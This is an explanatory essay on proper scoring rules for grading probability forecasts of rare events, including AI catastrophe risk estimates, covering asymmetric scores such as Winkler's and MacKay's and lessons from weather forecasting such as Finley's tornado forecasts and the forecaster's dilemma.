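Patton proves that, under three conditions and given enough data, every Bregman loss ranks two forecasters the same way. One forecaster must have all the other's information, both must use correct models, and neither model can have errors from estimating its parameters on limited data. If any condition fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. People estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe are unlikely to meet any of these conditions. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) extends the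 analysis to forecasts that divide a whole into shares, and finds that the ranking can still depend on the loss when there are only two categories.

In one of Patton's examples, a quantity moves up or down by 1 on a coin flip and drops by 5 in a crisis, which happens 5% of the time. One forecaster knows the result of the coin flip in advance, and the other knows whether a crisis is coming. A loss with more weight on low values ranks the crisis forecaster first, while one with enough weight on high values ranks the coin-flip forecaster first. Both forecasters report honestly and make the best use of what they know, so the ranking depends on whose knowledge the grader considers more useful.

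Patton also compared forecasts of US inflation between 1982 and 2016. The Survey of Professional Forecasters beat a survey of consumers on squared error, but lost to it when the loss penalized over-predictions sufficiently more than under-predictions. Among individual professionals, forecaster 20 ranked above forecaster 506 when the loss penalized under-predictions more, and below 506 when it penalized over-predictions more. Forecaster 20's predictions averaged 3.4% and forecaster 506's averaged 1.6% (they didn't all cover the same dates), so it makes sense that a heavier penalty on under-predictions would favor forecaster 20. A third professional, forecaster 510, beat 506 under every loss Patton tried. The samples were short, and none of the differences Patton tested between the surveys was statistically significant.

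Patton advises telling forecasters the exact loss function in advance, because asking for "the mean" or "the probability" isn't enough when models are imperfect. A forecaster with a crude model can then fit it most closely where the score weights errors most heavily. Under a score with a step at 1%, an AI risk assessor would work hardest on whether each system's risk is 0.1% or 1%, and less on whether it is 30% or 40%.

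A grader may not know which thresholds deserve the most weight. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) studies a grader who has several candidate descriptions of users' thresholds and must distribute a fixed total weight, with a minimum at every threshold. The weight with the best worst-case guarantee follows the highest of the candidates at each threshold, scaled down to fit the total. In two experiments on artificial data, this weight improved the guarantee compared with equal weights or an average of the candidates, but models trained with it didn't consistently perform better. Choosing the weight well makes a score more relevant to its users but doesn't necessarily improve the forecasts.

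### Does an asymmetric score give forecasters a reason to hedge?

If a score penalizes one kind of error more heavily, a forecaster who might be wrong could think it safer to lean the other way. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) address this concern in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*. They study forecasts of amounts, such as next week's deaths from a disease, where the forecaster reports a whole distribution instead of one probability.

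Their first theorem compares a forecast whose spread is too wide by some factor with one that is too narrow by the same factor. The continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible cutoff, always penalizes the wide forecast more. The quadratic score (a relative of the Brier score for continuous amounts) always penalizes the narrow one more, and the spherical score treats them equally. For the logarithmic score, the result depends on the distribution. It penalizes the narrow forecast more for a normal distribution, but for a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, it penalizes overestimating the rate more than underestimating it. In the Poisson case, a forecaster whose expected number of AI incidents is ten times too high has about 4.8 times the regret of one whose number is ten times too low.

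These asymmetries affect real rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading forecasters of US Covid-19 deaths under two proper scores, the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score. They used weekly state forecasts from April 2020 to March 2023, all entered under the same rules. The four forecasters with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the continuous ranked probability score, and the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places lower.

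In the hedging result, a forecaster knows exactly how an amount was distributed in the past but suspects that its spread has since changed by an unknown factor, equally likely to be up or down. If the forecaster has to report the same type of distribution, the old spread is generally not the best choice. For an exponential distribution, the best report is wider than the old distribution under the continuous ranked probability score or the logarithmic score, and narrower under the quadratic score.

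This comes from restricting what the forecaster can report, not from a failure of propriety. Buchweitz and colleagues note that if the forecaster knows how likely each change is, the best report is still the honest one, which is a mixture of all the possible distributions. A mixture of exponential distributions isn't itself exponential, so a forecaster who can report only exponential distributions has to choose among wrong answers.

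For a single yes/no event, an assessor who is unsure of the right probability can always report a weighted average of the possible values. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the right probability of failure is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. For any given report q, the expected loss, p · L(q, 1) + (1 − p) · L(q, 0), is linear in p, so averaging it over the assessor's uncertainty gives the same result as using the average p, which is 1.09%. That is the best report under every strictly proper score, including the one with a tenfold step. It is more than ten times the figure the assessor considers most likely, but it isn't inflated, because it is the probability the assessor actually believes.

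The same reasoning applies when an assessor thinks a 1% estimate could be off by a factor of ten, with the true probability equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The honest report is the average of the two, 5.05%. An assessor who reports 1% because it is ten times the low value and a tenth of the high one is reporting a lower probability than their own beliefs imply.

The argument assumes that the assessor assigns probabilities to the possibilities. An assessor who instead minimizes their largest possible regret will respond to the weights, but in the opposite direction from the one a cautious grader would hope for. If the right probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, this assessor reports 50% under the Brier score but 42% under the score with weight 6(1 − c), which penalizes underestimates more. The heavy weight on low thresholds increases the regret from a high report if the right probability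 turns out to be 0, so the assessor lowers the report to limit that regret.

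## Which proper scores are hardest on underestimates of rare events?

Of the scores in the table below, an asymmetric version of the Brier score from Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) penalizes underestimates most, but it does so heavily only for reports below a baseline that the grader chooses. The Brier and logarithmic scores both penalize a tenfold overestimate of a rare event more than a tenfold underestimate. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) raises a related concern, that proper scores may give too little weight to the tails.

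The table shows the regret of a forecaster who believes the event has a 1% probability. It includes a Poisson-type score that MacKay proposes for earthquakes, the boosting loss from machine learning, and two scores whose weights are powers of c.

| Score | Weight w(c) | Report 0.1% | Report 1.9% | Report 10% | Regret at 0.1% ÷ regret at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 0.000081 | 0.000081 | 0.0081 | 0.01 |
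| Logarithmic | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 0.0141 | 0.0026 | 0.0713 | 0.20 |
| Poisson-type | 1/c | 0.0140 | 0.0026 | 0.0670 | 0.21 |
| Boosting | ½(c(1 − c))^(−3/2) | 0.148 | 0.0106 | 0.161 | 0.92 |
| Power 3/2 | c^(−3/2) | 0.296 | 0.0208 | 0.296 | 1 |
| Power 2 (Itakura–Saito) | c^(−2) | 6.70 | 0.168 | 1.40 | 4.8 |
| Winkler, 1% baseline | 20,000 below 1%, 2.04 above | 0.81 | 0.000083 | 0.0083 | 98 |

Only the last column can be compared across scores, because a grader can multiply any score by a positive constant without changing what forecasters should report. The numbers in the other columns can be compared only within a row.

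### A score for earthquakes

MacKay considers how to pay somebody who forecasts an exceptional event, such as an earthquake, so that honesty is the best policy. Written as a loss, the score is:

- q − ln q if the earthquake happens
- q if it doesn't

The expected loss is q − p ln q, and its derivative is 1 − p/q. That is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the score is strictly proper.

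Suppose the right daily probability of an earthquake is usually below one in a million. A forecaster who reports 10% every day to be safe loses 0.1 on each day without an earthquake. If an earthquake happens, the logarithmic part of the loss is 2.3 for this forecaster and 13.8 for one who reported one in a million. The exaggeration therefore lowers the total loss only if earthquakes happen more often than about once in 115 days.

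For rare events, MacKay's score is almost the same as the logarithmic score, because −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small. They differ at high probabilities, where a report of 99.9% followed by no event loses 6.9 under the logarithmic score but only 1 under MacKay's. MacKay's score therefore penalizes a confident miss much more heavily than a confident false alarm. Its weight also falls as the reported probability rises from 0 to 1, so it always penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate of the same number of percentage points. However, it penalizes a tenfold overestimate 4.8 times as much as a tenfold underestimate.

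MacKay's other asymmetric proposal, the elliptical score, does even less to discourage low reports. It puts the most weight at a probability the grader picks, and he suggests using a crowd's average forecast. If the grader picks 1%, the regrets for reports of 0.1%, 1.9% and 10% are 0.0041, 0.0041 and 0.258. The weight falls off equally on both sides of 1%, so equal errors in either direction produce equal regret. The tenfold overestimate produces 64 times as much regret as the tenfold underestimate.

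### How steep does the weight have to be?

The logarithmic score gives about equal weight to the ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10%, but regret also depends on how far each threshold is from the forecaster's belief. If a forecaster believes 1%, the thresholds between that belief and a report of 10% are up to 9 percentage points away, while those between it and a report of 0.1% are at most 0.9 points away. The tenfold overestimate therefore incurs about five times as much regret as the tenfold underestimate. To penalize the underestimate more, a score's weight has to fall quickly enough as the threshold rises to offset the greater distances.

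Take the weight w(c) = c^(−a), where a larger a means a steeper fall, and let m be the factor by which the report is wrong. Substituting c = pu for an overestimate and c = p/u for an underestimate gives:

- regret if m times too high = p^(2−a) · ∫ from 1 to m of (u − 1) u^(−a) du
- regret if m times too low = p^(2−a) · ∫ from 1 to m of (u − 1) u^(a−3) du

The two integrals are identical when −a = a − 3, or a = 3/2. When a is greater than 3/2, the second integrand is larger for every u above 1, so the underestimate gets the larger penalty. Parulekar and Liu (2026) prove this result in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and use it to build a score for estimates of rare AI failures.

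The penalty for a tenfold underestimate is 4.8 times the penalty for a tenfold overestimate at a = 2 and 100 times at a = 3. The ratio still shrinks as errors get smaller. At a = 2, it is 1.6 for twofold errors and only 1.07 for errors of a factor of 1.1. Parulekar and Liu therefore advise graders to choose the smallest error they care about, decide how much larger the penalty for an underestimate of that size should be, and solve for a.

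A pure power weight can only be so steep, because the loss when nothing happens is the integral of c^(1−a) from 0 to q, which is finite only if a is below 2. At a = 2, a grader could drop the infinite part and use ln q instead, but a forecaster could then get an arbitrarily large reward every time nothing happened by reporting a probability close enough to zero. If the loss must be finite, a pure power weight penalizes a tenfold underestimate less than 4.8 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. A ratio of 10 would require an a of about 2.24.

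The boosting loss is close to the point where the two costs are equal. Boosting is a machine-learning method that combines many simple classifiers into a better one. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, converted the loss it minimizes into a proper score for probabilities:

- √((1 − q)/q) if the event happens
- √(q/(1 − q)) if it doesn't

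The boosting loss belongs to the **beta family**, whose weights are c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). It has α = β = −½, while the logarithmic score has α = β = 0 and the Brier score has α = β = 1, up to a constant. Near c = 0, these weights behave like the power weights above with a = 1 − α, so the boosting loss has a = 3/2.

If r is the square root of the reported odds divided by the believed odds, the regret under the boosting loss is √(p(1 − p)) · (r + 1/r − 2). Replacing r with 1/r leaves the regret unchanged, so the loss penalizes underestimating the odds by a given factor exactly as much as overestimating them by that factor. The table shows a slight difference because going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, while going from 1% to 0.1% divides them by 10.1.

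Buja and colleagues say the boosting loss is even more lopsided than the logarithmic score in its reliance on extreme probabilities, and they think boosting probably succeeds in spite of this. The loss is also symmetric between the event and its absence, so it is as steep near 100% as near zero.

### Winkler's baseline

Winkler wanted a better measure of skill, and the harshness toward low reports is a side effect. Under the Brier score, anyone who reports the base rate for a 1% event has an expected loss of about 0.01, which looks excellent but takes no skill. Reporting 50% for a coin flip takes no skill either, but its expected loss is 0.25, so average scores for rare and common events are hard to compare.

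Winkler's solution is to measure everything from a baseline probability b, such as the base rate. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, restate the formula. It gives points, so higher is better:

- ((1 − b)² − (1 − q)²) / T if the event happens
- (b² − q²) / T if it doesn't

The divisor T is b² for reports at or below the baseline and (1 − b)² for reports above it. The baseline report always scores 0, and a correct report of 0% or 100% scores 1, whatever the base rate. Winkler applied the score to a large set of precipitation forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

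The score stays proper even though its divisor depends on the report, because the baseline report scores 0 with either divisor, so the two halves meet there. In terms of thresholds, the weight is 2/b² below the baseline and 2/(1 − b)² above it, which is the same kind of step as in the previous section but much higher. With a 1% baseline the divisors are 0.0001 and 0.9801, so someone who believes 1% loses 9,801 times as much expected score by reporting 0.1% as by reporting 1.9%.

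The baseline also determines the size of the step. A baseline of 0.1% raises the ratio to 998,001, and a baseline of 50% lowers it to 1. A weather service can take its baseline from decades of rainfall records, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, so the grader would have to choose the baseline by judgment.

As with the tenfold step, the asymmetry applies only to errors that cross the baseline, so a badly placed baseline can make the score penalize overestimates more than underestimates. Suppose the baseline is 1% but the evidence about a particular AI system supports 0.1%. A tenfold overestimate (1%) then has a regret of 0.81, while a tenfold underestimate (0.01%) has a regret of 0.0081. The Brier score gives the same hundredfold gap.

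In a simpler version, Taggart and Loveday use the earlier score for a single user and set the threshold at the base rate. With a base rate of 1%, this score penalizes a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, but a forecaster who is already below the base rate can go much lower without increasing the penalty.

Iacopini and colleagues extend Winkler's idea to forecasts of amounts. Their score applies his formula to the forecast probability that the amount falls below each possible cutoff, then adds up the results. In one of their simulations, a setting near one end of the scale heavily penalized a forecast that was too low, and a setting near the other end penalized one that was too high. A grader could use the first setting to score forecasts of the damage an AI failure would cause.

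### How much does the choice change the rankings?

Take the two assessors who gave 0.1% and 10% to each of 1,000 AI systems. Under any of these scores, the low assessor wins if few enough systems fail. The scores differ in how many failures it takes for the high assessor to win:

| Score | Failure rate above which the high assessor wins |
|---|---|
| Brier | 5.05% |
| Logarithmic | 2.2% |
| Power 3/2 | 1% |
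| Winkler, 1% baseline | 0.56% |
| Power 2 | 0.47% |

Under the Brier score, the low assessor does worse than the high assessor only if systems fail at more than fifty times the rate the low assessor reported. Under the score with power 3/2, the two tie at a failure rate of 1%, which is ten times the low report and a tenth of the high one.

Rankings of real forecasters also depend heavily on the weights. Merkle and Steyvers scored ten forecasters of world events with a member of the beta family that emphasizes high probabilities (α = 9, β = 3). The resulting ranking correlated at 0.81 with the Brier ranking but only 0.31 with the logarithmic one. The forecaster ranked first under the beta score was sixth under the Brier score.

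They also compared 624 individual forecasters with the crowd's average forecast. Most questions asked whether something would disrupt the status quo, such as a change of leader or a new conflict. The crowd average beat 519 of the individuals under the Brier score, but only 333 (53%) under a score that emphasizes low probabilities (α = 0.4, β = 3.45). The average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it was sometimes too low when something did. This is a reason to be careful about averaging many assessors' estimates of AI risk and then judging the result by its Brier score.

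Even that score, which emphasizes low probabilities, penalizes a tenfold overestimate more than a tenfold underestimate. Its weight near zero grows like c^(−0.6), much more slowly than the threshold rate of c^(−3/2). Someone who believes the probability is 1% would still have more than ten times as much regret from reporting 10% as from reporting 0.1%.

Merkle and Steyvers suggest choosing the cost ratio α/(α + β) first, since it acts as a decision threshold. When this ratio was between 0.2 and 0.8, the remaining choices made little difference to their results, but the results varied more at more extreme ratios. The thresholds for AI catastrophes are likely to be far below 0.2, so a grader can't assume that two reasonable-looking scores will agree.

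Parulekar and Liu found a reversal when they compared methods of estimating rare AI behavior. The methods estimated how often a small language model would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its top prediction. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and earlier researchers had measured them by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions. An existing method, QLD, tended to overestimate. The paper's method, GA-AMLS, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

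With a = 3/2, GA-AMLS had the lower loss on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With a = 2, QLD did better because it tended to overestimate and so avoided the heavy penalties for underestimating. So a steep score, even a proper one, can favor an estimator that is usually too high over one that is closer to the truth on average.

For "catastrophic-risk audits", Parulekar and Liu suggest values of a between 3 and 6. Under pure power weights, these values would penalize a tenfold underestimate between 100 and about 350,000 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. They can use such steep weights partly because they compare each estimate with a measured probability instead of a single outcome. The measurements are still imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion tries, which gives a standard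 error of about 48%.

### The price of steep weights

With Winkler's score and a 1% baseline, an assessor who reports 0.1% loses about 179 points if the system fails and gains about 1 if it doesn't, so one failure cancels the gains from about 181 systems that don't fail. Suppose the assessor reports 0.1% for each of 100 systems whose real risk is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none fails, in which case the assessor scores 99 points and an honest colleague who reported 1% scores 0. If one system fails, the assessor scores −81.

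Under any strictly proper score, the lowest report wins when there are no failures, because the loss when nothing happens rises with the reported probability. Large penalties also don't necessarily reveal an underestimate sooner. Using MacKay's two-standard-deviation test, it would take about 1,960 systems to distinguish the honest assessor from the low one under the Brier score. It would take the same number under Winkler's score, which multiplies the difference between these two assessors and the effect of luck by the same amount. It would take about 1,070 under the logarithmic score and about 850 under the score with power 3/2, so steeper weights do help here.

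Steeper scores cause more trouble when the reported probabilities vary widely. Under the score with power 3/2, an assessor who reports one in a million loses 1,996 if the failure happens, as much as for 123 failures reported at 1%. Under the logarithmic score, the assessor loses only as much as for three such failures. With the steeper score, one event could decide the ranking of assessors who had each reported on hundreds of systems.

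A report of zero followed by a failure has an infinite loss under the logarithmic and boosting losses and under every power weight with a ≥ 1. But under Winkler's score with a 1% baseline, it loses at most 199 points. For his earthquake score, MacKay would probably forbid reports of zero, following Cromwell's rule that nobody should treat anything as completely impossible or certain. A forecaster could still report one in a trillion, so the rule doesn't keep the losses manageable.

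Capping the loss can make a score improper, as *AlphaBet* showed for the logarithmic score, and steeper weights make this worse. If a grader using power 3/2 caps the loss after a failure at 59.3, the loss for a report of 0.1%, anyone who believes the risk is below 0.40% does best by reporting zero. Under the capped logarithmic score, that threshold is about 0.27%.

A grader can avoid the problem by raising every report below 0.1% to 0.1% before scoring it, whether or not the system fails. This removes all the weight below 0.1% and keeps the score proper, but it gives forecasters no reason to distinguish 0.1% from one in a million.

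Parulekar and Liu keep the score strictly proper by replacing c^(−a) with (c + ε)^(−a), where ε is a small positive number. The weight is then positive and finite everywhere, so a report of zero has a finite loss even when a is 2 or more. When a = 2 and ε = 0.01%, a failure gives a loss of about 9,991 after a report of zero and 93 after a report of 1%. For probabilities well below ε, however, the weight is almost constant, so the score again penalizes tenfold overestimates more than tenfold underestimates. The grader therefore has to decide in advance the smallest probability the score needs to handle, and set ε well below it.

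## What has weather forecasting learned about scores that reward exaggeration?

Meteorologists have argued about how to grade forecasts of rare events since 1884. The score that started the argument rewarded forecasters for never predicting the event. Some of the later scores meant to fix this encouraged them to predict it too often.

### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued regular forecasts of whether conditions favored tornadoes in 18 districts. *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a history by the US National Weather Service (NWS), dates his tornado studies to 1878. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results of all 2,803 forecasts:

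| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley graded his tornado forecasts by the percentage that were correct, which was 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

Percentage correct treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so a forecaster scores best by predicting a tornado only when its probability is above 50%. This suits a user whose cost-loss threshold is 50%, but few people would wait for a probability that high before taking shelter. By the same cost-loss arithmetic, users with thresholds between about 0.9% and 28% would have done better by following Finley's forecasts than by always or never protecting themselves.

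Within six months, three critics had proposed other measures. Gilbert removed the successes that Finley could have expected by chance, which lowered Finley's score to 0.216 out of 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (55%) and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he had raised a false alarm (3%), which gave 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle's measure gave 0.142. Under Gilbert's and Peirce's measures, someone who always says "no tornado" scores zero. Murphy notes that later researchers rediscovered these measures, sometimes more than once, and still use them.

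Finley could forecast only "tornado" or "no tornado", so he could not report a 10% chance. Once forecasters gave probabilities, a score could reward them for reporting exactly what they believed. Brier proposed his score in 1950, and in 1967 Murphy and Epstein examined hedging in probability forecasts. Taggart and Loveday cite that paper for the now broad consensus that a score for probabilities should be proper. They also cite it for a strict view of hedging, under which a forecaster who says "no tornado" without being certain is hedging.

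### The wet bias

Forecasters may publish probabilities that are too high for reasons unrelated to scoring, even when a proper score is available. The best-known example is the "wet bias" in rain forecasts on American television and the web.

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 169,163 forecasts for 42 US locations, made between November 2004 and January 2006 for up to nine days ahead. Same-day forecasts gave an average 23.2% chance of rain, but rain fell only 18.0% of the time, a bias of 5.2 percentage points. The bias in next-day forecasts was 3.4 points. On average, forecasts overstated the chance of rain at every lead time except seven days, and the overall bias was significant in the warm half of the year.

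The Weather Channel's worst same-day errors were at low probabilities. It gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and rain followed only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were accurate enough to take at face value. A proper score penalizes this exaggeration. Under the Brier score, reporting 20% for an event with a 5.5% chance adds 0.021 to an unavoidable expected loss of 0.052. The exaggeration also leads users whose threshold for taking precautions is between 5.5% and 20% to take precautions that aren't worthwhile.

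Bickel and Kim's data can't show that anyone deliberately distorted a forecast, because they include the published probabilities but not what the forecasters believed. A commercial forecaster might still have a motive to overstate the chance of rain, since viewers probably resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine.

Bickel and Kim suggest another cause, the editing software. The channel's forecasters didn't set the probabilities directly. They changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the numbers. The forecasters rarely intervened more than six days ahead, and those mostly automatic forecasts seldom gave a 50% chance of rain. For eight days ahead, the channel forecast a 60% chance 4,082 times but a 50% chance only 95 times. The gap seems to reflect a rule about presentation more than the estimated chance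 of rain.

The National Weather Service's forecasts were biased too. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) compared the NWS with The Weather Channel and another private company, CustomWeather, using almost 13 million forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010. They found that the NWS did better than both companies one day ahead, but that its three-day forecasts underestimated the chance of precipitation by about 6 percentage points on average. A dry bias this large in a public agency's forecasts is a reason not to assume that every bias reflects what an audience wants to hear.

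In the later data, The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts were much closer to the truth. Across five regions, the share followed by rain ranged from 14% in East North Central to 18% in Central. But these figures combine forecasts for one to nine days ahead, so they don't show that the same-day forecasts had improved.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Bickel and Kim sorted cases by forecast and asked how often rain followed each one. Journalists and the public tend to start with a disaster instead and ask who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that grading forecasters this way discredits good ones and rewards those who always predict the worst.

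Suppose a flood has a 1% chance on each of 1,000 days and ten floods occur. An honest forecaster reports 1% every day and an alarmist reports 99%. On the ten flood days, the honest forecaster's average Brier loss is 0.98 and the alarmist's is 0.0001. Over all 1,000 days, the honest forecaster's average is 0.0099 and the alarmist's is 0.97.

If a score counts only the days when a disaster happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q has an expected loss of p · L(q, 1). This loss falls as q rises, so the best report is 100% for any p above zero.

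Giving disasters extra weight also rewards exaggeration, though less than ignoring the other days does. Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011 that if a grader multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best by multiplying the believed probability of each outcome by its weight, then rescaling the results to total 100%. For example, if days with heavy rain count five times as much as other days, a forecaster who believes the chance of heavy rain is 10% should report about 36%. Specialists made this mistake in a weighted logarithmic score published in 2007, which favors forecasts that put too much probability in the region of interest (Holzmann and Klar, 2017, *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation*).

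Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated observations of a quantity that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance. A second knows only the long-run distribution. The third, whom they call the extremist, has the first forecaster's knowledge but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows the average squared error of each:

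| Forecaster | All observations | Highest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. The same reversal occurred when the forecasters reported full probability distributions and Lerch and colleagues graded them with the logarithmic score or the continuous ranked probability score. The reversal depends on how predictable the quantity is. When forecasters can see most extremes coming, the best forecaster overall also scores best on the extreme cases. The dilemma is worst where even an excellent forecaster can rarely give a high probability in advance, as with earthquakes.

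Real economic forecasts showed a similar reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. A model whose parameters and volatility could change over time did best on the full record. For current-quarter inflation, its continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, was 0.143, compared with 0.167 for a simpler model with fixed volatility. But in the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, it scored worse than the simpler model, 0.236 to 0.214. In those quarters, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter. The exact scores are uncertain because this group has only about ten quarters, but scoring only those quarters is a poor way to choose a model, since it makes distant forecasts look better than near ones.

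This kind of grading can have serious consequences. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Lerch and colleagues also cite a study by Denrell and Fang, which found that economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who predicted extreme outcomes well tended to make worse predictions overall.

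### Stressing extremes without selecting them

The accepted remedy is to grade every forecast but give more weight to the part of it that concerns extremes. This works when forecasters predict an amount, such as wind speed, and report a whole distribution. Let Q(z) be the forecast probability that the amount exceeds z, and let Y(z) be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The **threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score** is:

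score = ∫ u(z) · (Q(z) − Y(z))² dz

For each cutoff z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "will the amount exceed z?" The grader chooses the weights u(z) in advance and could, for example, count only wind speeds above 25 meters per second. Because the weights depend on the cutoff and not on what happened, a forecaster who predicted such winds on a calm day still gets a penalty. Each Brier score is proper and the weights are fixed, so the weighted total is also proper.

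In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a version of the score that counted only cutoffs above the 95th percentile restored the correct ranking of the forecasters. The best possible forecaster had a loss of 0.018, and the extremist 0.575. This version also returned the economic model with changing volatility to first place for current-quarter growth and inflation.

The thresholds here are amounts, such as wind speeds, whereas the threshold c in earlier sections is a probability at which somebody acts. At each threshold, the threshold-weighted score is still a Brier score, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. Extra weight on high winds therefore increases the penalty for both kinds of error about high winds, not just underestimates. A single yes/no event has only one threshold, so the score is an ordinary Brier score multiplied by a constant.

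*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, by Allen, Bhend and colleagues, compares this remedy with a proper score that does use the outcome as a weight. Holzmann and Klar's method keeps only the part of the forecast above the cutoff, rescales it to 100%, and grades it if the extreme event occurs. The rescaling removes the incentive to exaggerate, but also any information about how likely the forecaster thought the event was. A forecaster who gave a heat wave a 1% chance would get the same score as one who gave it a 50% chance, if they agreed about how severe it would be. Holzmann and Klar therefore add a second proper score for the probability that the event occurs.

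Threshold weighting also has a weakness when extremes are very rare. If the cutoff is so high that no observation exceeds it, the forecaster who gave extremes the lowest probability gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues tested this with samples of 100 observations from a distribution in which extremes were fairly common. One forecast gave extremes somewhat too little probability, and a second gave them even less. As they raised the cutoff, their tests favored the better forecast less often and the worse one more often.

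Lerch and colleagues conclude that weighted scores generally do little to help tell good forecasts from bad ones. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the ordinary logarithmic score is in theory the better basis for comparison, because it uses all the data. Holzmann and Klar reply that real forecasts are usually all somewhat wrong, and the grader wants to know which is less wrong about the extremes. In their example, one forecast is right about high values and wrong about low ones, and the other is the reverse. With 100 observations, comparing the forecasts by the ordinary logarithmic score identified the one that was right about high values in about 2.5% of trials, no more often than by chance. Using a weighted version identified it in about 60%. So weighting helps when the forecasts have different faults and the sample contains enough cases in the range the grader cares about.

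### Are the forecasts of extremes reliable?

A good average score doesn't guarantee that users can take a forecast of extremes at face value. Recent work therefore checks **tail calibration** separately. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, require two things of a forecaster:

- The average forecast probability of exceeding a chosen extreme level matches how often the outcome exceeds it.
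- When the outcome does exceed that level, the forecast distribution of how far it goes matches what happens.

The second test uses only cases where the extreme occurred, so a forecaster could pass it while giving extremes far too much or too little probability. For a yes/no event, only the first test applies, and anyone who always reports the base rate passes it.

Wessel and colleagues applied these tests to forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations, counting winds above 12.5 meters per second as extreme. They tried a simple statistical model and two more flexible kinds of neural network. All three failed the tests, even though the researchers describe them as state of the art.

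Wessel and colleagues then trained the models again with an added penalty for poor tail calibration. Forecasts of extreme winds became more reliable, but overall calibration and performance got worse. The penalty is zero for a forecaster who reports the true distribution, so although it isn't itself a proper score, a model that could find that distribution would still do best by reporting it. The trade-off arises because real models can't match the true distribution everywhere. They also tried penalizing only errors in the second test, which improved the forecast severity of extreme winds but made the forecasts much worse on every other measure.

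### Equitable scores

Gilbert's objection to Finley led to another line of work. A forecaster who always says "no tornado" shows no ability to tell dangerous days from safe ones, so perhaps a score should give that forecaster no more credit than one who always says "tornado". In 1992, Gandin and Murphy called a score **equitable** if it gives all constant forecasts the same expected score.

Jolliffe and Stephenson showed that a smooth score for yes/no probabilities can't be both proper and equitable. Taggart and Loveday avoid this conflict with a score that has a jump. It is the earlier score for a single user, with the threshold set at the base rate, b, so the penalty is 1 − b for a miss and b for a false alarm.

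A forecaster who always reports a number above b has a false alarm whenever nothing happens, so the average loss is (1 − b) · b. A forecaster who always reports b or less misses every event, so the average loss is b · (1 − b), which is the same.

Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of Finley's cases, so this score penalizes a miss 54 times as heavily as a false alarm. Always warning and never warning both have an average loss of 0.0179. Finley's forecasts have an average loss of 0.0085, a reduction of 52.3%, which equals Peirce's measure from 1884. Finley would have maximized his expected percentage correct by predicting a tornado only when its probability was above 50%, whereas the threshold under Peirce's measure would have been 1.8%.

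An equitable score can't be strictly proper, because every report has the same expected loss when a forecaster believes that the probability equals the base rate. With a base rate of 1%, somebody who reports 90% every day does as well on average as somebody who correctly reports 1%. Taggart and Loveday see no reason to require equitability, because some constant forecasts are better calibrated than others.

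The same problem affects equitable scores for forecasts of amounts, such as temperature. Taggart and Loveday give the example of a place where daily maximum temperatures average 20°C with a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster there expects 28°C, give or take 4. Under one such score, the forecaster could report a margin of 1, which is far too confident, or 9, which is far too vague, instead of 4 and expect the same result.

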